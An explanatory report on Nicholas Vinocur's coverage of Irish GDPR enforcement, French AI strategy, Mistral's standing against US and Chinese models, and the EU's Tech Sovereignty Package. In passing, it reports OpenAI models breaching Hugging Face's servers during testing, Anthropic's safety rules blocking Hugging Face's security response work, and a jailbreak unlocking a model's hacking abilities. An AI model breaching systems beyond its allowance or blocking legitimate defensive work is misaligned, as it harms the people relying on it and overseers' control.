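# Nicholas Vinocur and Europe's debate over tech sovereignty and AI competition

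## Who is Nicholas Vinocur, and what is known about his technology reporting?

Nicholas Vinocur is a journalist at POLITICO Europe, the European arm of the American political news organisation. He has covered France, technology policy and, most recently, foreign affairs. All three subjects touch on a long-running argument over tech sovereignty, which is Europe's ability to develop, obtain and govern critical technology without depending on a foreign government or company. A government can pursue it by backing a national champion, a company given political or financial support to compete with foreign rivals, or by writing rules that foreign companies must follow to serve European customers. The best-known example of such rules is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets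 duties according to risk and adds rules for general-purpose models. People disagree about whether laws like these hold European companies back.

### Career

Vinocur has a BA from Yale and worked at Thomson Reuters, the parent company of the Reuters news agency, before he joined POLITICO in April 2015, according to *Politico promotes Vinocur to editor at large* (Ahmed, 2022), a notice on a trade site for business journalists. He was France correspondent and technology editor, and then editor of POLITICO Pro, but Ahmed gives no dates for these jobs.

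A France correspondent follows one country's politics and economy, which under President Emmanuel Macron has included an agenda for home-grown technology companies. A technology editor also commissions and shapes other people's reporting. POLITICO Pro is a subscription service for people who follow legislation for work, so its editor handles policy detail that a general reader would skip. In November 2022 Vinocur became editor at large. Ahmed describes the post as covering major political and policy topics, in news and longer analysis, with colleagues in Brussels, elsewhere in Europe and across the Atlantic. The job included the Friday edition of Brussels Playbook, POLITICO's morning newsletter on EU politics.

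By 2026 he was chief foreign affairs correspondent for Europe and still a co-author of Playbook, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's speaker page, *Nicholas Vinocur*. The forum, a conference in Greece, put him on two panels, one on European security from the Mediterranean to the Black Sea and one on a series of Franco-German policy papers. Judging by the titles, technology is no longer his main subject.

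You can't infer much about a reporter's opinions from his beat, because editors assign subjects, and a technology editor in Brussels has to cover the GDPR whether or not he likes it. Even a critical finding is weak evidence of his views, since a reporter who concludes that a privacy regulator is slow may want tougher enforcement or may think the law is unworkable.

The research for this account did not include Vinocur's POLITICO articles, only what other people wrote about his work and what he said elsewhere. Much is therefore unknown, including how he sourced his findings, how much room he gave to the other side, and what he has written for POLITICO about European AI companies.

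### The 2019 investigation of Ireland

In April 2019, eleven months after the GDPR took effect, Vinocur published a long article on how Ireland was enforcing it.

National authorities enforce the GDPR, each in its own member state. A company that operates across the EU might otherwise have to deal with all of them, so the law's "one-stop-shop" makes the authority in the country of its main EU establishment its lead regulator. For most large American internet companies, that country is Ireland. Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, named Facebook, Twitter, WhatsApp, Google, Airbnb and Microsoft among them in testimony to a US Senate committee on 1 May 2019 (Dixon (2019), in *Statement of Helen Dixon, Commissioner, Data Protection Commission of Ireland*). Tax is a large part of the reason they were there. Ireland's headline corporate tax rate was 12.5%, against an EU average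 of 22.5% (Meyer (2019), in *Europe's privacy laws are tough*, a profile of Dixon for Fortune).

A Facebook user in Vienna can complain to the Austrian authority or directly to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), but the DPC leads the case. It investigates, hears the company and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned. If they object and cannot reach agreement with the DPC, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision. The DPC then issues the final decision and any fine, which can reach 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge the decision in court.

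The arrangement gives companies one main regulator to deal with. It also made one office responsible for the privacy cases of much of the internet industry. By Dixon's count, that office had 135 staff and received 5,839 new complaints in eleven months.

Vinocur's case, as others described it, was that Ireland was badly placed to regulate big technology companies. The Irish Times' *US senators to question Irish Data Protection Commissioner* presented this as an industrial policy argument that Ireland, having built its economy around multinationals, made a poor regulator of social media giants that were also its employers. In *Why Isn't GDPR Being Enforced?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2019) described a long article arguing that Ireland had "too cozy a relationship" with Silicon Valley to regulate it effectively. McNeice (2019), in *Data Protection Commission refutes criticism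 of its relationships with big tech*, reported for the Irish station Newstalk that the article also aired concerns from French and German authorities.

That week, Radio Nova's *Data Commissioner Refutes Claims Ireland Is Soft On 'Big Tech'* (2019) quoted Vinocur as saying that Irish academics, researchers and data protection experts mostly reported the same experience of "lax enforcement". He added his own view that seeing an investigation through and imposing a major fine was "potentially dangerous for the Irish economy". That danger would give a regulator an incentive to go easy on an employer, but it would not prove that the regulator did so. Dixon denied it, telling Meyer that autumn that there had been "absolutely none" of the political pressure critics suspected.

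The DPC immediately replied that it had 16 investigations into big technology companies under way, seven of them concerning Facebook. Its head of communications, Graham Doyle, added that data protection agencies across the EU would have a say in any sanction. Jess Kelly, a Newstalk reporter, told listeners it was factually wrong to say the DPC had not acted at all, because it had taken a major case to the EU's Court of Justice about Facebook's data transfers to the United States.

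Kelly had a point, but it was narrower than it sounds, because that dispute went back to a complaint the Austrian activist Max Schrems made in 2013, years before the GDPR applied, and by April 2019 it had produced no penalty under the new law. Open inquiries are also consistent with the criticism that nobody had yet been sanctioned. Daragh O Brien, a regular critic of the DPC whom the article quoted, raised a more awkward objection for Vinocur. According to a note Schneier added on 13 May, O Brien believed that he had been misquoted and that the piece was not entirely fair. Schneier does not say which words were at issue, so the objection is hard to assess.

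A week later, Dixon gave the senators higher figures of 51 large-scale investigations, including 17 into the big platforms. They covered, among other things, a Facebook breach that may have exposed millions of accounts and the company's storage of hundreds of millions of passwords in plain text, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commissioner opens investigations into 17 tech multinationals*. Dixon expected the first investigations to finish over the summer. By late October her investigators had completed reports on WhatsApp and Twitter, but she told Meyer that a final decision was unlikely that year. She said the companies would probably litigate and "we cannot take any shortcuts".

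So Vinocur was right about the state of enforcement in 2019, and the delay lasted longer than Dixon had forecast. But the delay doesn't prove favouritism, since fear of losing on appeal could also explain slow decisions. The evidence from funding is mixed. The office had grown from 27 staff to more than 140 since Dixon's appointment in 2014, but the government's next budget gave her only a third of the extra funding she had asked for.

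### Enforcement since 2019

Progress stayed slow for some time. The International Institute of Communications' *Ireland criticised over data protection* reports that Germany's data protection regulator claimed to have sent Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) more than 50 complaints about WhatsApp, none of which had been closed. The only Irish fine the article recorded up to then was €450,000, against Twitter. The DPC replied that German courts had overturned fines imposed by Germany's own regulator. Willem Debeuckelaere, who had headed the Belgian authority until 2019, told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) that in a major Facebook case the Irish seemed to be "pulling out all the stops to avoid taking a decision", according to ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure*. *Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU's fightback* (2025), published by European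 Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign network critical of the DPC, reports that as of 2021 the DPC had issued decisions in four of the 196 cases in which it claimed the lead.

Then the large fines began. The table draws on a list in *The Seven Year Itch* by Schroeder and Villegas Bravo (2025), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington. The last two entries draw on the DPC's announcements.

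| Date | Company | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | WhatsApp (Meta) | €225 million | Transparency |
| September 2022 | Meta | €405 million | Children's data |
| November 2022 | Meta | €265 million | Data leak and weak security |
| January 2023 | Meta | €390 million | Forced acceptance of personalised ads |
| May 2023 | Meta | €1.2 billion | Transfers of data to the US |
| September 2023 | TikTok | €345 million | Children's data |
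| October 2024 | LinkedIn | €310 million | Targeted advertising |
| December 2024 | Meta | €251 million | Data breach |
| April 2025 | TikTok | €530 million | Transfers of data to China |
| September 2026 | Google | €403 million | Location data |

These ten fines total about €4.3 billion, of which Meta, Facebook's parent company, accounts for some €2.7 billion. The largest arose from the same transfer dispute that Kelly had cited in 2019. It is hard to conclude from this list that Ireland simply protects its big employers. EDRi responds that the DPC fined reluctantly, under pressure from the European Data Protection Board, and this argument has some merit. At least seven of the Irish cases went through the Board's dispute procedure, according to Niamh Sweeney, one of Ireland's three current commissioners, who spoke at a conference in 2026. Bracy (2026) reported her remarks in *New Irish Data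 Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*.

The DPC had levied about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026, but companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Under Irish law, a court must confirm a fine before it falls due. Companies have 28 days to appeal and three months to seek judicial review, and they can also try to annul any binding decision the Board has issued. Sweeney said 13 of the 15 large inquiries the DPC had concluded were in litigation. She expected the precedents to speed up later cases.

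The Google case gives an idea of the timescale. The complaints behind it date back as far as 2018, as The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026) noted. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened its inquiry in February 2020, examining how Google had handled location data up to that month, and announced its decision on 21 September 2026, more than six and a half years later. The DPC (2026) found that people could have been unaware that Google was using their location to influence them with advertising, and gave the company six months to comply. By November Google was contesting the fine, as The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reported.

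The decisions still have value when fines go unpaid. Sweeney argued that orders to change a product often achieve more than fines, and gave the example of Instagram and TikTok, which had to make the accounts of under-18s private by default. The DPC has also done more routine work, concluding 208 valid cross-border complaints as lead regulator in 2025, 43% more than the year before, according to the annual figures it published in June (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

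Sweeney's appointment revived the suspicion that Vinocur wrote about. She had worked for Meta, and in October 2025 a group of civil society organisations wrote to the European Commission of their "extreme concern" about the DPC's independence, in a letter that EDRi (2025) published. Sweeney replied that scrutiny was appropriate and that she would take no part in decisions on Meta or on related matters from her years there. Dixon has since joined a law firm that acts for Meta, which the Irish Examiner opinion piece *Ireland is big tech's lapdog* cited as another example of the revolving door.

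In June 2025, Dixon said that the government had never pressured her over how her office ran its investigations, and that recent academic research contradicted the claim that Ireland was softer than other regulators (Law Society of Ireland's *EU data meetings sometimes 'politicised'* (2025)). A year later, she called the one-stop-shop system "at best a partial success" (Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026)). She explained that the GDPR had never set out detailed procedures for cross-border cases, so the early ones led to disputes at every step. A new Procedural Regulation partly corrects this. Herke Kranenborg of the European Commission's legal service, speaking personally at the same event, agreed with those who would send the biggest cases straight to the European level.

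That diagnosis fits the later record better than favouritism alone does. A regulator determined to protect its country's employers would probably not have fined Meta six times, even under pressure from other authorities. But a system that sends so many cases through one national office and then that country's courts will be slow whatever the commissioners' motives, and a company with good lawyers can make it slower. The delay matters a good deal for tech sovereignty, because a power to govern foreign technology is worth less if it takes eight years to use.

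### What Vinocur has said about Europe's technology rules

Outside POLITICO, Vinocur has commented on technology policy in his own name at least once since the Radio Nova interview. In a Bluesky post on 16 February 2025, he wrote that Europe was "stuck with its tech rules", listing the GDPR, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, which deals with online content, and the Digital Markets Act, which deals with the market power of large platforms. He wrote that US Vice President JD Vance and others were targeting these laws. He also wrote that an author of one of the laws, whom he did not name, had admitted that they had become a major irritant but thought that withdrawing them would be "suicide". Vinocur himself added that enforcement looked unlikely and that the rules might end up as "lettre morte", a dead letter.

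The unnamed lawmaker, not Vinocur, used the word "suicide". "Stuck with" could express exasperation or just describe a political bind. His forecast has been only moderately accurate so far. The DPC fined TikTok two months later and Google the following year, so the GDPR is not a dead letter, although the unpaid fines lend that description some support. The pressure has also led the European Commission to propose changes to both the GDPR and the AI Act in a November 2025 package called the Digital Omnibus, which Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* describes as an attempt at simplification.

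The interview and the post contain no view on whether Europe can build AI companies to match the American and Chinese ones. They also don't mention Mistral, the French company on which many hopes for a European competitor rest.

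## Can France build an AI company that competes with US and Chinese rivals?

France was trying to build a world-class technology company well before Mistral existed. In 2017, Emmanuel Macron promised a "startup nation", a subject within Vinocur's old France beat. *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers*, a Bloomberg article carried by Energy Connects in June 2026, says the promise "never fully delivered". Macron has since tried again with AI.

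### From research money to data centres

The attempt began in March 2018, when the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI and Macron responded with a national strategy backed by about €1.5 billion of public money. Clara Chappaz, France's AI envoy, told Bloomberg that the strategy came from Macron's "intuition that France had everything", by which she meant mathematicians, carbon-free nuclear power and a growing startup sector. The sum now looks modest, since Mistral alone raised twice as much in September 2026.

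In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of investment. Most of this was money that private companies and foreign funds said they would invest over several years, largely in data centres, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2018 figure of €1.5 billion, which the state itself intended to spend. Macron wanted the investment to help Europe compete with Stargate, an American data-centre programme that its backers had announced a month earlier with a headline figure of $500 billion.

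Some of the French pledges have grown. MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, has doubled the projected capacity of its project to 3 gigawatts, and the Japanese group SoftBank has said it will invest up to €75 billion in France. Both figures describe plans rather than working data centres, and Energy Connects calls SoftBank's ability to finance its many AI commitments an unknown. Other pledges have come to nothing. Fluidstack, a cloud-computing startup, promised €10 billion for a supercomputing site and then abandoned it. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, never made a planned investment despite being offered substantial public subsidies.

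France has an advantage in electricity. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it was pausing a data-centre project in Britain, France's main European competitor in AI, because of energy costs and regulation. But SoftBank's three planned sites in northern France would together need nearly twice the output of the country's most modern nuclear plant, and local opposition to data centres is growing. Macron cannot stand again in 2027, and investors don't know what his successor will want.

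Even if every project goes ahead, much of the AI infrastructure in France will be foreign-owned or foreign-made. The largest backers are Emirati and Japanese, and the data centres will probably run on American chips and American cloud services. French courts and regulators would have authority over these sites, and France would collect the taxes. But the owners would decide who gets the computing capacity and at what price, and the US government would decide which chips could be exported to them. This is a weak form of tech sovereignty, though better than having no data centres.

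### Mistral as national champion

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, was a co-founding adviser, so the company had good political connections from the start. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, that year with open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models that stay on servers they control.

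Mistral is a fairly good example of a national champion. Macron has urged France's largest companies to work with it, and Mensch often visits the Élysée. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is a shareholder. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving the French military access to Mistral's models. Mistral also lists the European Space Agency as a customer.

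But Mistral has never been purely French. In February 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest €15 million in the company and offer its models through the Azure cloud. The investment was small, but the deal gave Mistral a sales channel that no European cloud company could match. It also embarrassed politicians who had presented Mistral as an alternative to American technology.

The latest funding round, in September 2026, shows the same mixture on a larger scale. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral reports raising €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion and calls this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Its valuation had nearly doubled, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round. The co-leads included the Scaleup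 Europe Fund, which is the European Commission's, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026), so the round includes public money. Investors also included the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, Nvidia, Salesforce's venture arm, funds managed by BlackRock and the Californian investor Andreessen Horowitz.

Foreign shareholders don't necessarily make a company less useful to France. A minority investor in Seoul or California can't switch off a model that a French bank runs on its own servers. Dependence on foreign hardware matters more. *‘Getting control where we can’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Lacroix, now Mistral's chief technology officer, told a conference in June that today "there is no equivalent in Europe" to the advanced chips that mostly American companies make. Lacroix thought it was too early for Mistral to design its own chip.

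Mistral has instead moved into data centres. Gerut reported that 50 megawatts of its own compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) were due that summer. Mistral says it trained its current flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European facilities. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number of chips at 4,000 and the training time at roughly two months. The cluster draws 10 megawatts, which Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use" in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

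Ten megawatts is very little compared with the pledges. The MGX project is meant to reach 3,000 megawatts, 300 times as much. If training sped up in proportion to power, which it wouldn't quite do in practice, a site that size could repeat Mistral's two months of work in about five hours. Most of the French AI capacity that politicians talk about has not been built yet, and Mistral has no automatic right to use it once it is.

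Mistral's *European AI: A playbook to own it*, from April 2026, proposes policies to close the gap. It calls for a four-year "AI Blue Card" that would let researchers and engineers work anywhere in the EU, with applications processed in 15 working days. It also proposes a fund for 500 joint PhDs a year between universities and AI companies by 2030. Mistral would remove overlaps between the EU's digital laws and let companies report on the AI Act and the GDPR through a single portal. Mensch writes in the foreword that Europe must also "drive demand for homegrown AI", of which Mistral would be the most obvious supplier.

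Mistral's self-interest doesn't make its proposals wrong. The company says it has had to send its chief executive abroad for basic paperwork, so it has direct experience of the single market's problems. But easier visas and simpler forms would take time to have an effect, and they would do little to close Europe's funding gap. According to the playbook, Europe has 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States and around 40% for China.

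### How far behind is Mistral?

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent AI testing company, combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. The October revision made the index considerably harder. The table combines the scores from that revision with updates from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which Artificial Analysis published in November. Mistral's score comes from *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article written with some help from AI.

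| Model | Developer | Can customers download it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, US | No | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, US | No | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | No | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Yes | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | No | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Yes | 26 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above all of these. Mistral was 36 points behind OpenAI's best model, 20 behind the best Chinese one and 10 behind Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A preview of Large 4 had scored 38 on an older version of the index, which Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* as the best result outside the United States and China. The later score of 26 comes from a different version, so the drop doesn't mean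 that the model got worse. Four Chinese developers were ahead of it on the old version too.

Mistral looks better on coding. It reports a score of 48% on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, while using 47% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes and customers pay for) per task. That is a good result for a cluster of 3,800 chips. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64% of prompts, but preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%.

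Several of the company's larger claims are less well supported. Mistral says it leads open-weight models on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept an AI's changes, with 19.7% against 19.3% for China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Two days before Mistral published that, Artificial Analysis had a version of the DeepSeek model at 28% on the same benchmark, using its own test software. Scores that vary this much can't establish a lead of less than half a point. Stock also told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular", but a chart in Mistral's release puts it at 51% on a general cybersecurity index, behind DeepSeek at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo at 56%. It does have the highest score of any model on one test of reproducing and then repairing a software flaw, but Mistral acknowledges that several leading American models score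 near zero there because they refuse the task.

The claim to have the best open model in the West may not have lasted either. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed frontier models, the most capable at the time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind. These short delays show that a developer can trail the leaders and still offer something close to what they sold a few months ago. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, has done this, but Mistral has not yet, judging by its index score.

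Money helps explain why. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a year) at more than $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. Mistral's record €3 billion round is worth about $3.4 billion at roughly $1.15 to the euro. Anthropic takes in that much every 19 days, and would match Mistral's entire valuation with about four and a half months of sales. Anthropic has to pay enormous computing bills out of this revenue, but that spending funds its next model, while Mistral has to raise comparable sums from investors.

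### Does Mistral need the best model?

Mistral responds that many customers care more about control. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries, who worry that someone could cut off their access to a closed model. This happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for nearly three weeks. A bank that had built its fraud checks on one of them would have had to find a replacement quickly, which it could have avoided by running downloaded weights on its own computers.

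Control also matters when a supplier's safety rules block work that a customer needs done. In July, after OpenAI models breached the servers of the AI model host Hugging Face during testing, Hugging Face's security team tried to respond using Anthropic's models. Anthropic's safety rules blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model.

The open model they chose was Chinese, from Z.ai. Any model with open weights gives customers control, so those who want it can get it from Moonshot or DeepSeek, with better scores. Stock replies that future export controls might restrict Chinese models, and that someone could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because Stock himself says that nobody can cut off access to public weights, and this is as true of Chinese weights as of French ones. Export controls could deny customers the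 next version, but not the one they already have. The second point is stronger, because nobody can fully inspect a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for hidden behaviour. A defence ministry would be reckless to ignore that risk, and a bank might be too.

So Mistral's natural customers are those who want their own copy of a model and won't accept a Chinese one. Lacroix told Gerut that coming from Europe made the company "seen as more neutral", which could help in countries that want to depend on neither the US nor China. Mistral counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. But ASML led Mistral's previous funding round, so it has reasons to buy besides the quality of the product. Mistral also gave no revenue figure when it announced the new round, which makes it hard to tell large contracts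 from pilot projects.

There is also some evidence that a second-tier model is good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If so, a model that ties with GLM-5.3 on coding should be able to earn money. Large 4 is also cheap per token. Maier gives its price as $2.10 per million output tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40.

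A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use, because a weaker model may use more tokens or need several attempts. Nolan reported that Artificial Analysis found the preview of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, and LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called running costs its biggest flaw. The October release produces fewer tokens, which should reduce the cost. American companies also compete in cheap models. Meta's Muse Ember scores 36 on the Intelligence Index, ten points more than Large 4, at a third of Claude Haiku's cost per task.

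The case against Mistral is that the gap will matter more as companies give AI models longer jobs. Companies can tolerate slightly worse email drafts, but a model that fails halfway through a day's programming wastes the day. Even a board that cares about sovereignty will eventually notice the advantage of a competitor whose model finishes the job. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working at a computer's command line, Mistral's Large 4 completes 41% of tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 about 61%. Customers may accept that difference for their most sensitive work and buy American models for everything else. Mistral would then keep the contracts where secrecy matters most but lose the sales volume that pays for better models.

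Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* suggests that Mistral, though clearly behind in the model race, may still find a market elsewhere. That seems about right for the next few years. Hosting, customising and securing models for European institutions could support a large business even if Mistral never ranks first on an index. But its models must stay close enough to the Chinese open models that customers don't feel they are giving up much performance, and at 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral is currently too far behind. The €3 billion should buy much more than 10 megawatts, so the next flagship will be a fairer test of whether Mistral's problem is compute or something money can't fix as quickly.

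## Can Europe become less dependent and more competitive at the same time?

A European bank that chooses Mistral over a better American model gives up some performance for protection against losing access. European governments face much the same trade-off over cloud services and chips, but some policies avoid it. If faster permits let a data centre open two years sooner, Europe becomes both less dependent and more competitive. Requiring ministries to buy from European suppliers also reduces dependence, but it may leave them with more expensive or weaker tools.

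### How dependence becomes leverage

A foreign government has leverage when it has legal power over a supplier that customers can't quickly replace. It can threaten to interrupt the service unless it gets what it wants, and may never need to carry out the threat.

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly an interruption can happen. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

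Officials were worried about hacking. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but said the technique it had seen demonstrated revealed only minor, previously known flaws. The administration considered the risk more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported.

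The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) called the arrangement "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The US government wasn't trying to coerce Europe, since American customers lost the models too and the concessions came from Anthropic. But cutting off access would also work against Europe. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, customers had almost no warning, and the government restored supply only after it got commitments. The US also has demands of Europe. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that the US has increased its pressure on the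 EU to weaken its digital rules, which Vinocur wrote about in his 2025 post.

If the US used this leverage, American companies would lose European sales and their customers would start looking for alternatives. That makes a general cut-off unlikely. Cutting off a single institution or product would cost the US much less.

Cloud services are a bigger worry than AI models. A company can often switch to another chatbot in a few days, but moving a hospital's records and software to another provider can take many months. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026). The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

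### The Tech Sovereignty Package

That proposal belongs to the Tech Sovereignty Package, which the Commission presented on 3 June, nine days before the order against Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), the package consists of two proposed laws, a strategy for open-source software, and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy sector. The first law, the Chips Act 2.0, would support advanced chip design and manufacturing and cap permit times at 12 months, as Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) explains. The second, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), deals with data centres and public purchasing.

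Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the sums attached to the package as an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. But most of these are targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise, so they are more like Macron's €109 billion than a budget.

AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training advanced models, are the part of the plan that matters most to model developers. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is about €4.3 billion each, more than Mistral's record funding round. CADA would also let the Commission recognise "frontier AI priority projects" and help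 them get computing time. A company like Mistral could then train on far more compute than it can afford to own, although the gigafactories would presumably run mostly on American chips.

CADA's other supply-side aim is to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2030. Governments would designate zones with simpler procedures, and the Commission wants operators everywhere in the EU to get all their permits in less than 18 months.

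CADA would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels" for public buyers. It would grade the cloud services that AI models run on, but not the models. The table summarises the levels and shows the share of public-sector uses that Commission officials assumed would need each one.

| Level | Proof | Who could qualify | Assumed share of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-assessment | Most providers with suitable EU-based services, including the big American ones | 70% |
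| 2 | Independent audit | Foreign-controlled providers too, if they have safeguards against foreign access and interruption | 20% |
| 3 | Independent audit | European-controlled providers, and those from countries the Commission approves | 9% |
| 4 | Independent audit | European-controlled providers with effective European control over the software | 1% |

If these assumptions are roughly right, American companies could still compete for about 90% of public-sector uses.

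Every public body that buys cloud services for its own use would need at least level 1. Within a year of the law's entry into force, governments would have to identify the public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, policing and energy, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. A body that had to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so. Buyers could claim an exemption if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more.

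Private companies in critical sectors such as banking could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later require some companies to do them and specify how they must reduce the risks.

American ownership would be a serious obstacle at level 3. The Commission could approve a foreign country only if that country had no measures to compel a provider to disrupt its service, and none that impeded the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The June order concerned AI models, not cloud services, but it relied on the kind of power these conditions rule out. The US therefore seems unlikely to qualify.

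The country where a provider has its main establishment would have exclusive power to enforce the framework. This is close to the GDPR arrangement that put Ireland in charge of many American companies. CADA at least sets deadlines for recognising a service. The national authority would have 60 days to assess an application, other authorities would have another 60 to object, and the Commission would settle any remaining dispute.

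None of this is law yet, and the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed the proposal as in progress on 18 November. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in November that members of the European Parliament wanted the act to give Europe more control while helping its industry compete. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. The law would apply a year after it enters into force, so some public bodies could still be changing providers at the end of 2029.

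### The price of buying European

Paying more for a European supplier is a bit like insurance. Suppose a hospital pays €1 million a year for an American cloud service and a European equivalent costs 20% more. The extra €200,000 is worth paying if there is a 1% chance each year of losing access to the American service and that loss would cost the hospital €20 million. The same surcharge would probably be a waste for a payroll system that could wait a few days. The calculation also changes if the European service is less secure or breaks down more often, because the hospital would then be accepting common technical problems to avoid a rare political risk.

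France wants to go further than insurance. Its governments have long argued that the US and China favour their own suppliers, so Europe puts its companies at a disadvantage by buying from whoever offers the best deal. There is also an economic argument for favouring European suppliers. Cloud providers and AI developers have high fixed costs, and a reliable public customer lets a small company spread them over more sales. That should lower its prices, and the preference might eventually pay for itself.

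Governments with a stronger free-trade tradition, such as Sweden's, worry that preference for European suppliers will raise costs and invite retaliation against European exporters. A supplier with guaranteed customers also has less reason to improve. The French argument works only if the protected companies eventually become competitive, and governments are not very good at withdrawing support from those that don't.

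Industry is divided, partly by self-interest. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that the critics who considered CADA discriminatory were mostly from outside the EU. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the proposal in *Cloud & AI Development Act* but wanted openness to trusted partners. European cloud providers want stricter rules. In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), their trade association, CISPE, praises the definitions at level 3 and above but complains that subcontractors could get around them.

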